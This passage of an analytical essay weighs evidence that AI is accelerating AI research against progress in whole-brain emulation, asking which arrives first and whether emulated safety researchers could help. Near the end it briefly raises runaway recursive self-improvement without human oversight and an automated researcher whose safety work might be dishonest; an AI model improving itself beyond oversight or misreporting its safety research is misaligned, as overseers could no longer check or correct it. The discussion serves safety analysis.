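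These rates are closer to the *k* of 1,000 in Hanson's economy than to Critch's ten million. They are also a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks. A model may write several pages of reasoning about a diagram that a person understands at a glance, yet produce in a minute a program that would take that person a day. As with emulations, extra machines can run more copies of an AI but can't speed up a single copy without limit.

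AI companies now use a lot of AI labour in their research. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each workday of human labour. Before June, they had worked less than the staff. The typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

The staff still set the pace in some respects, because they choose the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale a system up. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. An emulated researcher could do the planning from the first day, since the person it came from could.

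### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

The most striking evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers measure the model's prediction errors with a number called the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

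AI agents may have caused the change, since they had become much more useful to researchers by then, but gw offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved the problem, it could apply all that human work together and use computing power it already had. If gw is right, the fall should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop should keep it going. A few months of results from one company are not yet enough to tell which explanation is correct.

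The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, raises a similar doubt. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores each sped up once, to about twice their earlier rate of increase. OpenAI's did so in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's speedup came when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and its agents were then too weak to have done the research. Anthropic's speedup might have the same cause.

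Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, lists this omission among the features of loss as a measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A company could therefore make large gains in the second stage that loss would not show.

Direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary. Technical workers told METR that it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies each researcher is more than twice as productive. The smaller gain in productivity is consistent with large increases in code producing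 only modest increases in finished software.

### Choosing better experiments

Code is only part of research, and a fast researcher gains little if most of the time is spent waiting for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. It set eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and allowed each attempt 40 hours of experiments on a single AI chip. The researcher under test, human or AI, described each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts took part, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard.

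Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. It could match the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours of experiments. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A fast mind badly needs ways to shorten its waiting, and these results measure progress on that. The models were reaching good results much sooner, but their final scores, regardless of how long they took, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

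In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and to decide what would make it give up on an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53 per cent more, but the margin of error includes no gain at all. A subjective week between experiments may therefore help less than the stories about fast minds suggest, at least for a mind that is not learning anything new.

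The models also made mistakes that the strongest experts avoided. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment to see how much of an improvement was luck. When the researchers withheld the scoring method, which is often unavailable in real research, the two models they tested this way became about half as efficient.

None of the 540 classified AI solutions contained a component that was not already in the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments. But none of the human solutions did either. Of those, 72 per cent combined known methods and only 8 per cent changed one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent a component, so the result does not show that AI cannot do it.

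### How strong the loop has to be

A loop of AI research can make progress faster without running away. Cunningham and colleagues work out where the boundary lies by multiplying the strengths of three links:

*strength = (gain in algorithms from research) × (gain in research from AI) × (gain in AI from algorithms)*

Each gain is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. If the strength is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of computers. If the strength is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding researchers or computers. This threshold corresponds to *b* = 1 in the equation for engineers who copy themselves.

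Cunningham and colleagues set the first link at 1, based on past trends. They estimate the third link by finding that a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6.

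Even a loop of that strength would eventually multiply the progress that comes from growing budgets by 1/(1 − 0.6), or two and a half, if all the links stayed constant. The 9 per cent figure also rests on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. Their calculation suggests that AI was not in a runaway in September 2026, but it is only weak evidence that one would not begin in the following year.

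### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and an AI company could have a million brilliant researchers queueing for the same machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how far thought can replace experiments. They used estimates of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their equation for the growth of algorithm quality, *A*, is

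*dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ*

*F* is research effort, which combines computing power and labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. σ is the same elasticity of substitution that Demirer and colleagues measured for software, and it describes how easily labour can replace computing power.

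If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power fairly well, and software alone can produce an explosion when φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1. But with φ above 1, an explosion could happen even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The two estimates of σ contradict each other. The first was 2.58, because computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages and companies had bought so much more of it that it seemed to be replacing labour. The second estimate counted experiments close to the size of the company's best model, which had become more expensive as the models grew. It was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is close enough to zero to mean that thought cannot replace experiments at all.

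If labour and experiments have equal weight, a thousand times as many researchers would produce about 330 times as much research on the first estimate, but no more than before on the second. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, because they had a figure for only one company in one year.

How much a fast researcher could speed up AI progress probably depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they predict it well, the researcher can learn a lot from tests that need little compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes a more optimistic view, concluding from past software progress that the feedback from AI improving AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Better algorithms also reduce the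 compute each experiment needs, so compute may limit research less as algorithms improve. But if companies respond by building larger models, each full-size test will again need a lot of compute.

Recent reports from the companies support both sides. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to AI's recent gains in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders usually assume. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

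AI also needs computers to run the automated researchers themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this use but leaves out experiments. It divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Better software can let the same computers run more AI researchers, but adding researchers will not help for long if the remaining tasks still need people. Emulations would avoid that problem because they could do every task that a human researcher can do at a desk. They would still have to wait for experiments, and running a detailed model of a brain would leave fewer computers free for those experiments.

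### How far brain emulation has got

Brain emulation has no feedback loop comparable to AI doing AI research. Scientists published a map of the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet turned it into an emulation that convincingly reproduces the worm's behaviour. Few people have worked on the problem, so the delay partly reflects a lack of funding.

Brain maps have grown much larger since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025, with about 166,000 neurons. That year the MICrONS project also published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a human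 brain has 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly brain mapped in 2024.

Researchers have run some of these maps as programs. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model treats every neuron in the same simple way and does not learn, so it reproduces some of a fly's circuits but does not emulate a particular fly.

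The largest detailed simulations still run slowly. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. It contained about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, a *k* of about 0.03. Its designers built it from general data about mice, so in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms it is a simulation rather than an emulation of any individual.

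A map of connections also leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argues that most chemicals drift too slowly to contribute to rapid thought, except across the tiny gaps between neurons. The rest of the signalling must be electrical and take place at cell membranes. Dalrymple therefore thinks an emulation could ignore most of the chemistry inside a neuron.

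But proteins in the membrane control those electrical signals. There may be dozens of important kinds, in amounts that vary from place to place, and a picture of the cell's shape may not show them. He put the chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle at about 70 per cent. He put the chance at about 30 per cent for glia, the brain cells that support neurons and also affect how they signal.

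His argument from speed is stronger for a mind that has to react than for one that has to learn. Learning can take hours or days and may depend on the slow chemistry that the argument leaves out. An emulation without that chemistry might hold a normal conversation but could not spend a hundred subjective years becoming an expert. Stories about fast minds depend on the processes that are hardest to measure in a short experiment.

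Zanichelli and colleagues expect that physical and ethical limits will probably always prevent scientists from recording the activity of every neuron in a living human brain, so models of human neurons would have to rely on what researchers learn from animals. In the 2023 discussion, Dalrymple proposed checking the methods on organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record all the activity in a clump, then slice and scan the tissue and see whether a model built from the scan predicts the recording. But an organoid has no memories or habits, so this test would not show whether a scan preserves a person.

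### Which comes first

These obstacles make it very likely that AGI will arrive before human emulations, unless something stops AI. Dalrymple described his plan as the first he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, assuming unlimited funding. Sandberg's simulations gave a median date of 2064 for human emulation. By contrast, OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

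Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that success on eight small problems carries over to the largest projects. Even if the forecast is ten years too early, superhuman AI would arrive before Dalrymple's date.

AI could bring that date forward. It already traces neurons through microscope images, and according to the 2023 discussion, it would probably help next with modelling and microscope design. The hardest parts to speed up would be building and repairing the machines, running biological experiments and working out what a failed model has left out. One estimate in that discussion is that a particle accelerator would need about a year to scan a whole human brain with X-rays. An AI that could plan and carry out all this work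 would already be close to doing what people wanted emulations for.

If AGI comes first, fast emulations would lose most of the advantage that makes them dangerous, because emulated engineers would have to compete with AI and emulated negotiators would face AI at least as fast as they are. Anyone who still controlled that AI could decide how many emulations to allow and how fast they could run.

### Whether to work on emulation anyway

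Opponents of emulation research worry that it would make AGI arrive sooner, because AI developers could use the partial brain models that come first. Those models would lack the memories and affections that might make a complete human copy trustworthy. On this view, a finished emulation would be valuable, but a project that stops between 5 and 95 per cent of the way does harm, and most would end in that range. Filling gaps in the models with machine learning makes the problem worse, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to train it to be human.

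The objection applies less to mapping a brain's connections, because such a map is mostly a record of one brain and need not reveal how the brain learns. The objection also weakens as AI improves. Companies have built systems that write most of the companies' code and prove famous theorems without a map of any brain, so they have fewer dangerous ideas left to learn from neuroscience. A discovery about how people learn so much from so few examples would be an exception, since AI still needs far more data than a child does.

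The case for going ahead with fast emulations starts from the shortage of time to make AI safe. A project could copy safety researchers and run the copies faster, instead of trying to make the researchers more productive. A hundred emulated researchers at a *k* of 100 would each have a century to think in one clock year, for a total of 10,000 years of work. People would understand their motives better than those of an AI given the same job, and the emulations could check the AI's work at roughly its own speed.

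Emulated minds could help with AI safety research only if they existed in time. OpenAI hopes that its automated researcher will also work on safety, and that system may arrive more than ten years before the first emulation. But it would be a poor substitute if nobody could tell whether its safety research was honest, and that is the case in which an emulation of a trusted person would be most useful.

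Emulation could arrive first only if AI companies slowed down. Pachocki proposes that they adopt common limits on the loss of their models and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Kaplan agrees that they "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". These limits might hold for months or a few years. To give emulation a chance of arriving first, they would have to hold for well over a decade in every country that could train a leading model, even as the computers and methods needed to break them got cheaper.
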